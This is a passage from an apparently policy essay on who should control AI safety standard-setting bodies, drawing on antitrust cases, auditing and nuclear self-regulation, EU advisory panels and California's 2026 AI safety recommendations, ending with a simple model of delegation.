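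John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The US Supreme Court recounted in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) that he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied with the code. Hardin helped to draft it. ASME's staff then followed their normal routine and passed the letter to Hardin, as chairman of the relevant subcommittee.

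ASME let a chairman reply without consulting his subcommittee if he called the reply "unofficial". Hardin did so, and a staff member signed his reply and sent it on ASME's stationery without checking it. The reply warned that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was bad engineering, because a device mounted high enough would still cut off the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

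Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but at James's suggestion it added a paragraph warning about them. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the affair in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover that James had helped write the original inquiry, and praised him for "conducting himself in a forthright manner". His role became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had to sell everything except the lawsuit for salvage value. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable for what its officers did in its name, and the parties eventually settled for $4.75 million.

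Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought it unfair to expose a non-profit society to ruinous damages over one fraudulent answer when it received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. The majority replied that only ASME could systematically prevent such abuses. With so many inquiries, a standards body's board may see little of its work. The letter that damaged Hydrolevel went out without a vote of the full committee, so a balanced committee would not have stopped it.

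Something similar could happen with the biological test. Suppose a small developer protects its model by having a person review suspicious requests within an hour, and a competitor asks the standards body whether a safeguard with a delay counts. If one officer can answer alone, that officer's employer matters more than the board's make-up. The body could publish every interpretation and require a second signature from someone in another interest category. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends industry participation when interests are balanced and members fully disclose their own. In James's case, disclosure would have helped only if it had covered the letter as well as his job.

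### A packed meeting

Opponents of a product can also bring in enough new voters to defeat it. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1978 a maker of flexible plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, asked the association to add its product to the code. The code's expert panel agreed in December 1979, but the members who attended the next annual meeting would make the final decision.

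Steel companies made most conduit at the time. Allied Tube, the largest, agreed with the others to sign up new members just before the meeting. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including some of its own employees and sales agents, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. The steel group brought 230 recruits in total, according to Quimbee's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a study aid for law students. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it as instructed, it would have won by 226 votes without them.

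The manufacturer appealed to the association's directors, who decided that the steel companies had got round the rules but had not broken them. A jury then awarded the manufacturer $3.8 million, before the tripling that antitrust law provides. The trial judge cancelled the award, reasoning that the association was like a legislature and that antitrust law leaves companies free to lobby legislatures. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit restored it, and in 1988 the Supreme Court agreed, because a private association is not a legislature even when governments copy its code.

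The steel companies did have a safety argument, because scientists had reason to worry that this kind of plastic would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The case therefore shows that the safety question did not decide the vote, not that the vote made buildings more dangerous. It also shows the limits of balancing a committee. Manufacturers, electricians, utilities and testing laboratories all sat on the association's panels, but the meeting that could overrule them had no limit on any interest category. An AI consortium that lets any paying organisation join and vote would have the same weakness.

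### The dentists and active supervision

In North Carolina, practising dentists controlled the state board that regulated dentistry. It had six dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2015). Other dentists elected the six. In the 2000s, beauty salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth at lower prices, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about injuries.

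The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop whitening teeth, many of them warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The non-dentists left the state, according to the trade publication PYMNTS (2015). The board could instead have proposed a formal rule, which other state officials would have reviewed, or asked a court to decide whether whitening counted as dentistry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the board with suppressing competition. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that federal antitrust law does not apply when a state chooses to restrict competition.

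The US Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). It held that when a controlling number of a board's decision-makers are active participants in the market it regulates, the board shares the state's immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions as well as the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change them. The state must use this power in practice, and the supervisor cannot be an active participant in the same market.

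Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked what a "controlling number" was, and whether it could include a minority with a veto. FTC staff guidance from October 2015 suggests that it can. In one example, a board has three practising electricians and four other members, and new rules need five votes. The staff concluded that the state must supervise this board, because the electricians can block any rule. These numbers match those of the seven-member AI board with a three-seat industry bloc and a five-vote threshold. The guidance does not bind courts, but a state could not safely assume that having four outsiders on the board made supervision unnecessary.

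### What the dental case means for a state AI board

California's June draft gave business representatives two of the seven seats, which would probably not have been a controlling number if every member attended. The July draft added a practising accountant with experience of AI assurance. In a vote on which auditors to approve, the accountant would have been the market participant and the two business members would have been customers, so a court might have counted market participants differently for different decisions. If only four members attended a meeting, the two business members could have blocked any decision.

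A state that wants a company majority or near-majority on the board therefore needs an official outside the industry who reads each standard and can reject it. For the biological test, the official would have to ask why the board chose 10 points and whether that choice disadvantages some developers for no good safety reason. Checking that the board held a hearing would not be enough. This kind of review slows the board down and requires technical staff, whom states may struggle to hire. Allensworth found that few states even arguably supervised their licensing boards.

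Without supervision, the board would lose its immunity, but someone suing it would still have to prove that it had restrained competition unreasonably. Within about two years of the dental decision, more than a dozen people and companies had sued state licensing boards, according to Allensworth. In Texas, the telemedicine company Teladoc challenged a rule requiring doctors to see new patients in person first. The legislature dropped the requirement in 2017, and Teladoc ended its case.

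The doctrine protects competitors better than it protects the public. A small developer could sue over a standard that shut it out of the market. But if the board set the threshold at 40 points and passed every model, no competitor would have lost sales, and antitrust law would offer no remedy. The dental case addresses the danger that worries Cohere's Aidan Gomez, but it does little about the weak rules that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected. It also applies only to state boards. A purely private body, such as the planned AI authority, has no state immunity to lose and faces antitrust law just as the fire association does.

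### Auditing before and after 2002

Congress went further with company auditors and took standard-setting for audits of public companies away from the profession. The accountants' own association had written the standards, and the large firms checked one another through peer review. In December 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. At about the same time, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean peer review report. In July 2002, after another huge fraud came to light at WorldCom, also an Andersen client, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

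| Feature | Before 2002 | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes auditing standards | A committee of the accountants' association | The board, with approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Who checks audit firms | Another audit firm, every three years | The board's inspectors, every year for firms with more than 100 public clients |
| Accountants among the members | No upper limit | Exactly two of five |
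| Members' other work | Usually practising accountants | None; members serve full time |
| Main source of money | The profession | Fees on listed companies and brokers |

Exactly two of the board's five members must be or have been certified public accountants, and if one of them chairs the board, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. This guarantees that somebody on the board understands auditing, while the other three can always outvote the accountants. The limit still leaves the accountants a good deal of influence. If they always voted together, the others voted separately, and three votes were needed, the pair would have half the voting power as measured by the Shapley-Shubik index, which is based on how often a voter's support is decisive. But neither may take a share of an audit firm's profits while serving.

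Several studies suggest that audits improved under the new system. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, which gave researchers a comparison group. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after its auditor came under the inspection regime, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reported in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reform, and that they tended to be worse than those that stayed.

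In a 2010 paper, however, Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman had found that clients paid attention to the old peer-review reports when choosing an auditor but did not seem to learn much from the PCAOB's new inspection reports, partly because the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes them within a year. PCAOB staff expected about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 to show serious deficiencies, up from 40% the year before. These results are hard to use as a measure of progress because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits and nobody produced comparable figures before 2002.

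An independent board did not stop the revolving door either. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees who hoped for jobs at the audit firm KPMG, or had just moved there, gave the firm confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI standards body with secret tests would have the same problem, because a developer could gain a lot by hiring someone who had seen the upcoming tests.

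It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from changing who sat on the board, because the same law also created the inspections, made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to clients. Lamoreaux compared auditors with and without inspection, so the result mainly supports having inspectors whom the industry does not employ. A board of practising auditors might never have sent inspectors, but no study has tested that.

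### The nuclear operators' institute

Industry control has also worked fairly well in at least one dangerous business. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set operating standards and check one another's plants. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, and senior utility executives fill INPO's board.

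INPO sends a team, including staff from other utilities, to each plant roughly every two years and grades the plant from 1 to 5, but does not publish the grades. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO's president read the grades aloud at a private annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant had done badly sat among peers whose businesses depended on his improving it. The industry's mutual insurer also adjusted premiums according to the grades.

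Emergency shutdowns, which operators treat as a sign of trouble, became far rarer in the following decades, and no American plant has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island. INPO is responsible for only part of this improvement, because the public regulator also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience. INPO's inspections have also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

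The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant's management during the 1980s, but the owner did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, while the plant was still closed, INPO sent the owner's directors a harsh assessment of the company's leadership, and the chairman and president soon left.

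### Which of INPO's conditions hold for frontier AI

Rees's title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. AI developers have some reason to think the same way, since a disaster involving one company's model might lead governments to restrict every company's models. But a lesser accident might only send customers to a competitor. The export-control order of June 2026 froze only Anthropic's models and imposed no burden on other developers. Since 1975, federal law has reinforced reactor owners' common interest by requiring all of them to help pay compensation after a major accident at any plant. No comparable law covers AI, although a legislature could write one.

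Peer pressure would probably work less well on AI developers than it did on nuclear utilities, even though the leading developers are few and their chief executives know one another. In the 1980s most utilities held regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's control room without learning anything that would help win its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's safeguards would see a direct competitor's secrets. Every nuclear utility also joined INPO, while Meta opposes a common AI body of any kind, and a developer that didn't join would have no grade to be embarrassed about.

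The oil industry's experience is a warning against copying INPO without the conditions it operates under. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that drilling companies create a similar safety institute to supplement stronger public regulation. It said the American Petroleum Institute could not be relied on to set drilling standards because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. But in 2011 the companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

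The condition AI most clearly lacks in the United States is a strong regulator. The NRC can close a reactor, but developers don't have to follow anything CAISI publishes. Europe comes closer, because the AI Office can enforce binding duties, but it has much less experience with AI models than the NRC had with reactors by 1987. Congress could create a regulator with the power to stop a release, and could make developers share the cost of one another's accidents. It would find it harder to make developers as open as the utilities, whose willingness to open their control rooms depended on not competing for the same customers.

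## Boards of independent experts, public members or officials

The groups that could control a standards body instead of AI companies have weaknesses too. Scientists may depend on company grants, members of the public may be unable to challenge an engineer, and officials may do what a governor or president wants. Most proposals mix these groups, so it helps to know what each is good for.

### Independent scientists

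Independent scientists can tell when a company engineer is wrong, and they don't work for a company that needs its model to pass. In the biological-weapons test, a microbiologist would know whether the harmless organism is a fair substitute for a dangerous one, and a statistician would object that 100 people per group is too few.

But AI companies supply much of the computing power and model access that AI research needs, so a strict limit on company funding would exclude many of the people who know the models best.

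Pham-Kanter's study of drug committees found that advisers with ties to both a drug's maker and its competitors voted much like advisers with no ties. This probably doesn't justify a gentler rule for AI standards. A vote on one company's drug can help the maker and hurt its rivals, or the reverse, so an adviser's ties to both can offset each other. A 10-point threshold applies to every developer, so a professor with grants from four of them may have four reasons to want a looser one. Public funding looks like a better remedy, since it reduces dependence on developers' grants without excluding anyone.

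Scientists and policy experts can also take company jobs later. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Marta Ziosi, Scott Singer and 11 colleagues, helped by five advisers, advised California on how to carry out its frontier AI law. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published the report on November 10, one of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had moved to Anthropic and one of the advisers, Dean Ball, had moved to OpenAI. Carnegie disclosed both moves. They aren't evidence that anyone biased the advice, and the report calls for stronger outside evaluation of the companies. A ban on such moves would protect a board's reputation but discourage people from serving if they expect to need another job when their term ends.

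### The EU's Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum

The EU has put scientists and interest groups in separate bodies. The European Commission chose the 60 members of its Scientific Panel for their expertise in AI. The AI Act requires them to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, take no instructions from anyone, and publicly declare their interests. The Act does not specify whether a research grant from a provider ends a member's independence, so the AI Office must decide how strict to be.

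The panel's most unusual power is the qualified alert. If its members suspect, for example, that a new model gives novices real help with biological weapons, they can send the AI Office an alert setting out the facts and their reasons. The Commission may then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or do nothing. It can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. The panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but it cannot adopt a standard, stop a release or compel a developer to answer.

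This division makes sense because knowing the facts does not give scientists the authority to decide. But how much influence the scientists have depends on the officials. American drug advisory committees cannot bind the FDA either, but Audrey Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that the agency had gone against their advice only 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, and that it was usually stricter than the committee when it did. Those committees mostly vote in public, so ignoring them exposes the FDA to public criticism. A confidential alert would put less pressure on the AI Office.

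Members of the Advisory Forum represent particular interests. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among commercial members, between small and large companies. The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, and it writes opinions when the Commission or the board of national governments asks for them. The Commission must also consult the Forum before requesting new standards. That requirement came too late for the standards JTC 21 is writing, which the Commission first requested in May 2023, before the Act created the Forum.

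A consumer group on the Forum can therefore tell the Commission that 10 points is too lenient, but it has no vote when national delegations adopt the standard. The same is true of companies on the Forum, but many of them also have employees in those delegations.

### Public members, workers and consumers

The main argument for public members is that the people who would bear the risk of a lenient threshold have a good claim to help set it. Workers and consumers can also know things that developers and professors don't. A nurse, for example, may know that her colleagues dismiss an AI system's warnings without reading them, which a benchmark would not reveal.

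When these boards fail, it is usually because public members are outnumbered or absent, as Allensworth found on American licensing boards. One remedy is to give public members half the seats. Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, once had a large majority of doctors, but since 2009 half its members have been lay people. This shows that a technical regulator can work with a half-lay board, but not that the change has made patients safer.

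Another remedy is a quorum rule under which the board can't act unless at least half its public members attend. On a board with three public members, two would have to attend, but any two could then block a decision by staying away. Paying public members properly and giving them their own technical adviser would address the causes of absence more directly.

Representatives of workers and consumers also have interests that differ from the public's. A union might support a very demanding test because it fears that a model will replace its members, and a consumer group might accept a weaker test to get a cheaper product. This doesn't disqualify them, since everyone knows whom they represent, but it is a reason not to treat either group as speaking for the whole public.

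In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a much larger role for public-interest groups than a board seat. Under what they called tripartism, a group would see everything the regulator sees, take part when the regulator negotiates with a company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulation works best when a company complies without a fight and the regulator forgives its small mistakes. This cooperation takes long relationships and a good deal of discretion, but the same conditions encourage regulatory capture. They wanted to keep the cooperation and add a third party that could expose a corrupt bargain.

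Suppose a lenient test would save a developer $10 million, and winning over the regulator would cost $6 million in favours and future jobs. The developer would come out $4 million ahead. If it also had to spend $6 million winning over a consumer group that can sue, it would lose $2 million. But many patient groups take money from drug companies, so a consumer group might cost much less to win over than the regulator. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the role contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had grown too close to the industry.

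They recognised that a zealous group could do harm by punishing companies that were cooperating. AI adds a secrecy problem, because a group that saw everything the regulator saw in the biological test would see the workable plans. A legislature could limit those files to a few vetted people, but each restriction would make it harder for a rival group to take over.

Some evidence suggests that organised outsiders make enforcement stricter. David Weil found in 1991 that American workplaces with unions were more likely to receive safety inspections than similar workplaces without them, and paid higher penalties for violations. Unions may be more common where the work is more dangerous in ways his data didn't capture, which could explain some of the difference. Unions also have members at the workplace every day, whereas a consumer group has nobody inside an AI company.

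### Elected and appointed officials

Voters can remove an elected official, or the politician who appointed an unelected one, but not a professor or a charity's nominee. This gives officials the strongest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. The same accountability also exposes the standards to politics, and the rapid changes of director at CAISI show how quickly a new administration's priorities can affect a technical office.

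Whether officials are elected or appointed may affect their decisions. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) compared American states that elect their utility regulators with states that appoint them, and found that households paid less for electricity where regulators were elected. They argue that people choose a governor based on taxes, schools, crime and many other issues, and few will change their vote over electricity regulation. A governor can therefore appoint regulators who please the utilities and lose little support. When regulators are elected separately, voters can choose them based on regulation alone.

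Electing regulators probably would not work for AI standards. People see an electricity bill every month, but few would notice a threshold moving from 10 points to 20, and the companies could pay for most of the advertising in an obscure election. Elections may also favour short-term benefits, given that earlier research linked elected utility regulators to worse credit ratings for the utilities.

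A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would combine officials with scientists in a federal AI agency with an expert advisory board. The officials would make the decisions, as in the EU. The experts would have more influence if the agency had to publish their advice and give reasons for rejecting it.

### Citizens chosen by lot

Members chosen by lottery owe their seats to nobody and have no career in the field to protect. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed a council of 100 citizens. If members are chosen at random, a larger council is more likely to reflect the public's majority view. Suppose 60% of the public, after hearing the evidence, would choose the 10-point threshold over a looser one. A random group of seven would have a majority for it about 71% of the time, and a random group of 100 about 97% of the time.

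Real assemblies are less random than this because most people who are invited decline. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 invitations in 2019, and 1,748 people replied. They chose 110 of them to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and concern about climate change, but they couldn't correct for whatever else makes someone willing to give up several weekends.

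In May 2026, California instead invited every resident to join an online deliberation about AI, which the Governor of California's office (2026) described as giving them a say. An open invitation reaches more people, but those who accept are likely to be those who already care most, including employees of AI companies.

Lay citizens can handle a difficult moral question. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, and 66% of voters backed repealing the constitutional ban the following year. But that assembly considered a few questions over many weekends, while a standards body has to revise tests constantly, and whoever chose the expert witnesses for each revision would greatly influence the result. Citizens chosen by lot would be better suited to setting the tolerable level of risk every few years and leaving measurement to specialists.

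### California's November 2026 recommendations

California chose officials. Three months after its legislature dropped SB 813's commission, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page set of recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered on September 18. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the same order moved up by about a year some deadlines in SB 813 and in AB 1405, a companion law on registering AI auditors.

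The Government Operations Agency prepared the report with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names them:

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter product leader who was the first White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and on legal and regulatory systems for AI
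- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study who once led the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called

None of the four was there to represent workers or consumers, and none is listed as working for an AI developer. But one of them, Hadfield, had an intellectual stake in the outcome. She developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and developers must pay one of them for oversight, and the report recommends something close to it. Her inclusion was reasonable, since the state presumably wanted her for her years of work on the problem. But conflict-of-interest rules don't cover attachment to one's own theory, and a panel that included a critic of licensed verifiers might have examined the idea more critically.

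The main recommendation is that the state should set baseline standards instead of letting each company write its own. The governor's summary applies them to "all AI companies", but Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says they would bind every large frontier developer, which could leave out start-ups. Independent verifiers would then test companies against the standards during training, development and deployment. The laws Newsom signed in September don't require any developer to hire an auditor.

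The state would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical competence. According to CalMatters, the report also asks the state to consider having officials assign verifiers to companies. Verifiers would have full access to the people and information they needed, according to Wiblin, and the state would see their unredacted findings. A company would have to prove that it complied, and if it couldn't, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it could.

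Other recommendations give the state emergency powers and more information:

- Officials could order an immediate shutdown if a model posed an imminent danger and its developer failed to act.
- Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days.
- They would report every quarter how much of their computing power went to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share.
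- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

Companies can still influence standards that the government writes itself. California's standards would refer to national and international ones, and company employees draft much of those. If the state copied ISO/IEC 42001, for example, it would adopt a text that a Microsoft employee edited. Wiblin adds that the report approvingly cites drafts from an outside group, Guidelight AI Standards. Agency staff could read all these documents critically, but only if the legislature paid for enough staff.

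### Objections and the state of the bill

Wiblin strongly supports the plan but expects problems with it. Companies might sue, arguing that compulsory reports violate free speech, that California is regulating conduct outside its borders, or that a shutdown order denies them due process. There are also too few qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth. A licensing rule can't fix that shortage quickly, and a strict one would worsen it at first.

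The report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. Its co-authors told CalMatters that a system of trained auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. That is plausible for the auditing profession in general, but an expert on biological weapons is not much help in finding bias in a hiring system. A board with worker or consumer members would probably have asked for a wider scope.

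Past experience suggests that the legislature may weaken the proposals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the strictest state AI bills have failed, while modest ones that resemble companies' existing practices have become law. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor on January 4, 2027, has promised standards, independent verification, incident reports and shutdown authority. Wiblin noticed that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI systems doing AI research. Becerra's campaign had promised a process that "includes industry input but is not captured by it", without explaining how to distinguish input from capture.

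None of this was law in early December 2026. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports Newsom's November 23 statement that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. On December 1 he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an executive order the next week so agencies could start preparing. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he didn't name the lawmakers, but that Senator McNerney has proposed setting safety standards and making evaluations mandatory.

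The legislative calendar left little time for a special session in December. Every bill from the old session died on November 30. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on December 7 and then break until January 4, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Micheli thought a December special session was unlikely.

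An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, though a few defections could defeat a strong bill. A law passed by simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended.

### Who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

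Even a board with no company members learns how models behave largely from other people's tests. If developers choose the testers, pay them and decide what they can see, the developers may influence the results the board uses to revise its standards.

Letting developers choose their auditors is a problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model's true advantage in the biological test is 12 points, so it ought to fail. With 100 people in each group, it would still pass by chance about one time in three. If the developer could commission five separate trials and submit the best result, the model's chance of passing would be more than 80%. Sending every result to the state, as the November report recommends, would prevent this. Assigning the auditor would also stop a developer from looking for the most lenient one.

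Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* defends a market in which licensed verifiers compete and companies opt in. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argues that this separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard. Competition could push verifiers to develop better tests, but also to be easy to work with, since the developer is the customer. The federal FRONTIER Act would try to control that second pressure through licensing. The Commerce Department would set minimum technical qualifications for verifiers and require them to be independent of the company they assess, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

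California's AB 1405 has similar rules. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. These rules deal mainly with an auditor's past and present ties and do less about the hope of being hired again.

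Bond ratings provide unusually clean evidence on how the source of payment affects an evaluator's judgment. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did in those years, and that the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers.

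Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system at some of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their measurements repeated. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Methods for measuring air pollution are also more settled than methods for testing AI models.

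California's report would make verifiers only partly independent of the companies they check. Officials might assign the verifiers, but the report also proposes funding a public computing service, CalCompute, with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors. This suggests that companies would keep paying their auditors. If each company instead paid a fixed amount into a common fund, no auditor would depend on a particular client. Assignment would also do less to protect independence if there were very few verifiers, because a developer that disliked its verifier could expect to be assigned the same one again soon and might try to stay on good terms with it.

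AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooked a danger would lose its own money, which gives it a reason to be thorough that a fee-paid verifier lacks. This incentive is weaker for the worst risks. If an insurer had $5 billion and a disaster cost $100 billion, the insurer could lose at most a twentieth of the damage, and it might set its premiums based on that smaller loss.

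An auditor that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them for access to their models. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them. METR said in 2025 that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had accepted free access to their models. Saurous's testimony suggests that paying auditors from public funds would leave some of the pressure in place, though one employee's account doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding.

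A legal right of access would help, but a developer could still answer questions slowly or send the least useful engineer. California's proposal on the burden of proof may do more to prevent this than an access rule would. If a company has to show that its model meets the 10-point threshold before it may continue development, withholding data from the verifier delays the company's own work.

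## How much discretion a board should have

Who sits on a board matters most when the law gives its members wide discretion. A legislature sets how much discretion they have mainly through the board's mandate, the instructions it gives the board.

### Three kinds of mandate

A legislature could write a mandate for the biological-weapons test in at least three ways.

| Mandate | Example | What the board decides |
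|---|---|---|
| Fixed numerical rule | A model fails if it raises novices' share of workable plans by 10 points or more | Little beyond how experts mark the plans |
| Goal with listed factors | Keep the risk of biological misuse low, considering its likelihood, its severity and the cost of safeguards | The comparison group, the threshold and the weight of each factor |
| Bare instruction | Ensure that AI models are safe | All of that, and which dangers to test for |

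AI laws already contain numerical rules, mostly to define which models they cover. California's frontier law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Starting in 2027, a state department will recommend updates, but only the legislature can change the figure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations and lets the European Commission adjust the threshold. The European rule is as precise as the Californian one but gives an executive body more discretion.

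California's SB 813 shows that a list of factors can still leave a board with wide discretion. According to the Assembly committee, the June 2026 draft would have required the proposed commission to write criteria for whether an AI system had "a level of risk that is appropriate in light of" its intended purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. This is formally a goal with listed factors, but it comes close to a bare instruction because it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The commissioners could have considered every factor and then chosen either 5 points or 40.

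The word "appropriate" still sets some legal limits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an agency told to regulate power plants where "appropriate and necessary" had to consider cost. A developer could have made the same argument about SB 813, whose list did not mention cost, but a California court would not have had to accept it.

In July, the committee proposed that the criteria be "objective and clearly defined". This would have required the commission to specify a number, but the legislature would still have given it no guidance on which one to choose. The commission had less discretion over its lower tier of standards, which could measure only whether a system met existing state law. Both tiers were voluntary, so a bad choice would have done less damage than in a binding rule.

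The phrase about appropriate risk was removed along with the commission. Much of the discretion now belongs to the verifiers, who propose their own metrics under the signed text in GovBuddy.

### A simple model of delegation

Political scientists use a simple model to work out when a legislature should delegate a decision. The version here simplifies the one in *Delegating Powers* (1999) by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran.

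Suppose the right threshold for the biological test depends on facts that legislators can't know when they write the law, such as how well novices will use next year's models. They know only that the right threshold has a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of s. The harm from a wrong threshold equals the square of its distance from the right one, so a four-point mistake is four times as bad as a two-point mistake.

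The legislature could fix the threshold at 10, for an average loss of s². It could delegate to a company-dominated board that always knows the right threshold but adds b points to it, for a loss of b². Or it could delegate to an independent board that has no bias but makes random errors with standard deviation e, for an average loss of e².

If s is 3, b is 2 and e is 1.5, the loss is 9 under the fixed rule, 4 under the company board and 2.25 under the independent board. The independent board does best because its typical error is smaller than the company board's bias. If poor access to models raised the scientists' error to 2.5 points, their loss would be 6.25 and the company board would do better. If the company board's bias were 4 points, its loss would be 16, and the legislature would do better to fix the number than to trust that board.

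Most real boards have some bias and make some errors. If the two are unrelated, the losses from each add up. A board with a bias of 2 and an error of 1.5 has a total loss of 6.25, which is lower than the fixed rule's, but raising the bias to 2.8 brings the loss to about 10.1, which is higher than the rule's.

An unbiased board can also reduce its average loss below e² if it knows how unreliable its evidence is. With these numbers, it should move only 80% of the way from the known average to its estimate, so if its tests point to 15, it should choose 14. This reduces its average loss from 2.25 to 1.8. A cautious, unbiased board will therefore rarely do worse than the fixed rule, even with poor data. A biased board could also subtract its bias but doesn't want to.

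### Why fast change favours delegation

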